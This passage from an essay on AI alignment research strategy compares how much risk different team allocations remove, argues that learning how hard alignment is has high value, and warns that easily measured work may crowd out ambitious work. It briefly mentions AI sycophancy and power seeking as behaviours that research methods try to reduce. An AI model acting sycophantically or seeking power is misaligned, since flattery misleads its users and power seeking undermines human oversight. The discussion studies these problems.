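The best choice also depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose it is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard. If it is easy, each team working on the tradeoff removes 1 point of risk, and each team looking for a deeper solution removes none because nobody needs one. If it is hard, a tradeoff team removes only 0.2 points and a solution team removes 1 point on average. Across both cases, the averages are again 0.6 points for a tradeoff team and 0.5 for a solution team.

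Uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting the effort. Ten teams working on the tradeoff would remove 6 points on average, while five teams on each approach would remove 5.5. But extra teams usually add less than the first ones, because the first ones take the best ideas. If every team after the fifth on the same approach adds half as much, ten tradeoff teams remove only 4.5 points, so the even split, which still removes 5.5, is better. Differences in skill also favor a split, since a mathematician who is good at finding counterexamples may not be good at running training experiments.

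Finding out how hard alignment is could be worth more than pursuing either aim. If one team could settle the question at the start, the other nine could all choose the right approach and remove 7 points. A real answer would probably be worth less because it would come late and be uncertain. But if a test showed whether today's methods were likely to fail on more capable models, funders would know where to put most of their money, and governments could use the result to help decide whether to slow down.

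One objection to the mixed approach is that measurable work may crowd out the rest, even if funders intend to support both. A researcher who raises a safety score can publish within months, while one looking for a deeper method may have nothing to publish for years. AI systems that do research cheaply could widen this gap by producing hundreds of measurable results. They may also keep to familiar ideas. In Chen's study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, results on the main tests were at least as good. In the wider audit, however, the novel method did better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

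Automation could instead free human researchers to work on problems without clear scores, if agents take over the problems that have them. That depends on employers and funders paying for work whose progress is harder to see, so they may have to reserve money for it.

Funders could still ask for evidence of progress, because ambitious work can have measurable steps. ARC can check whether its estimators beat random testing on a given network, and a breaker can show that a proposed training method fails. The ARC researcher says it would be "a huge red flag" if researchers kept failing to find good simple examples of structure in trained networks. Funders could use such tests to decide when to stop paying, without expecting the project to improve this year's models.
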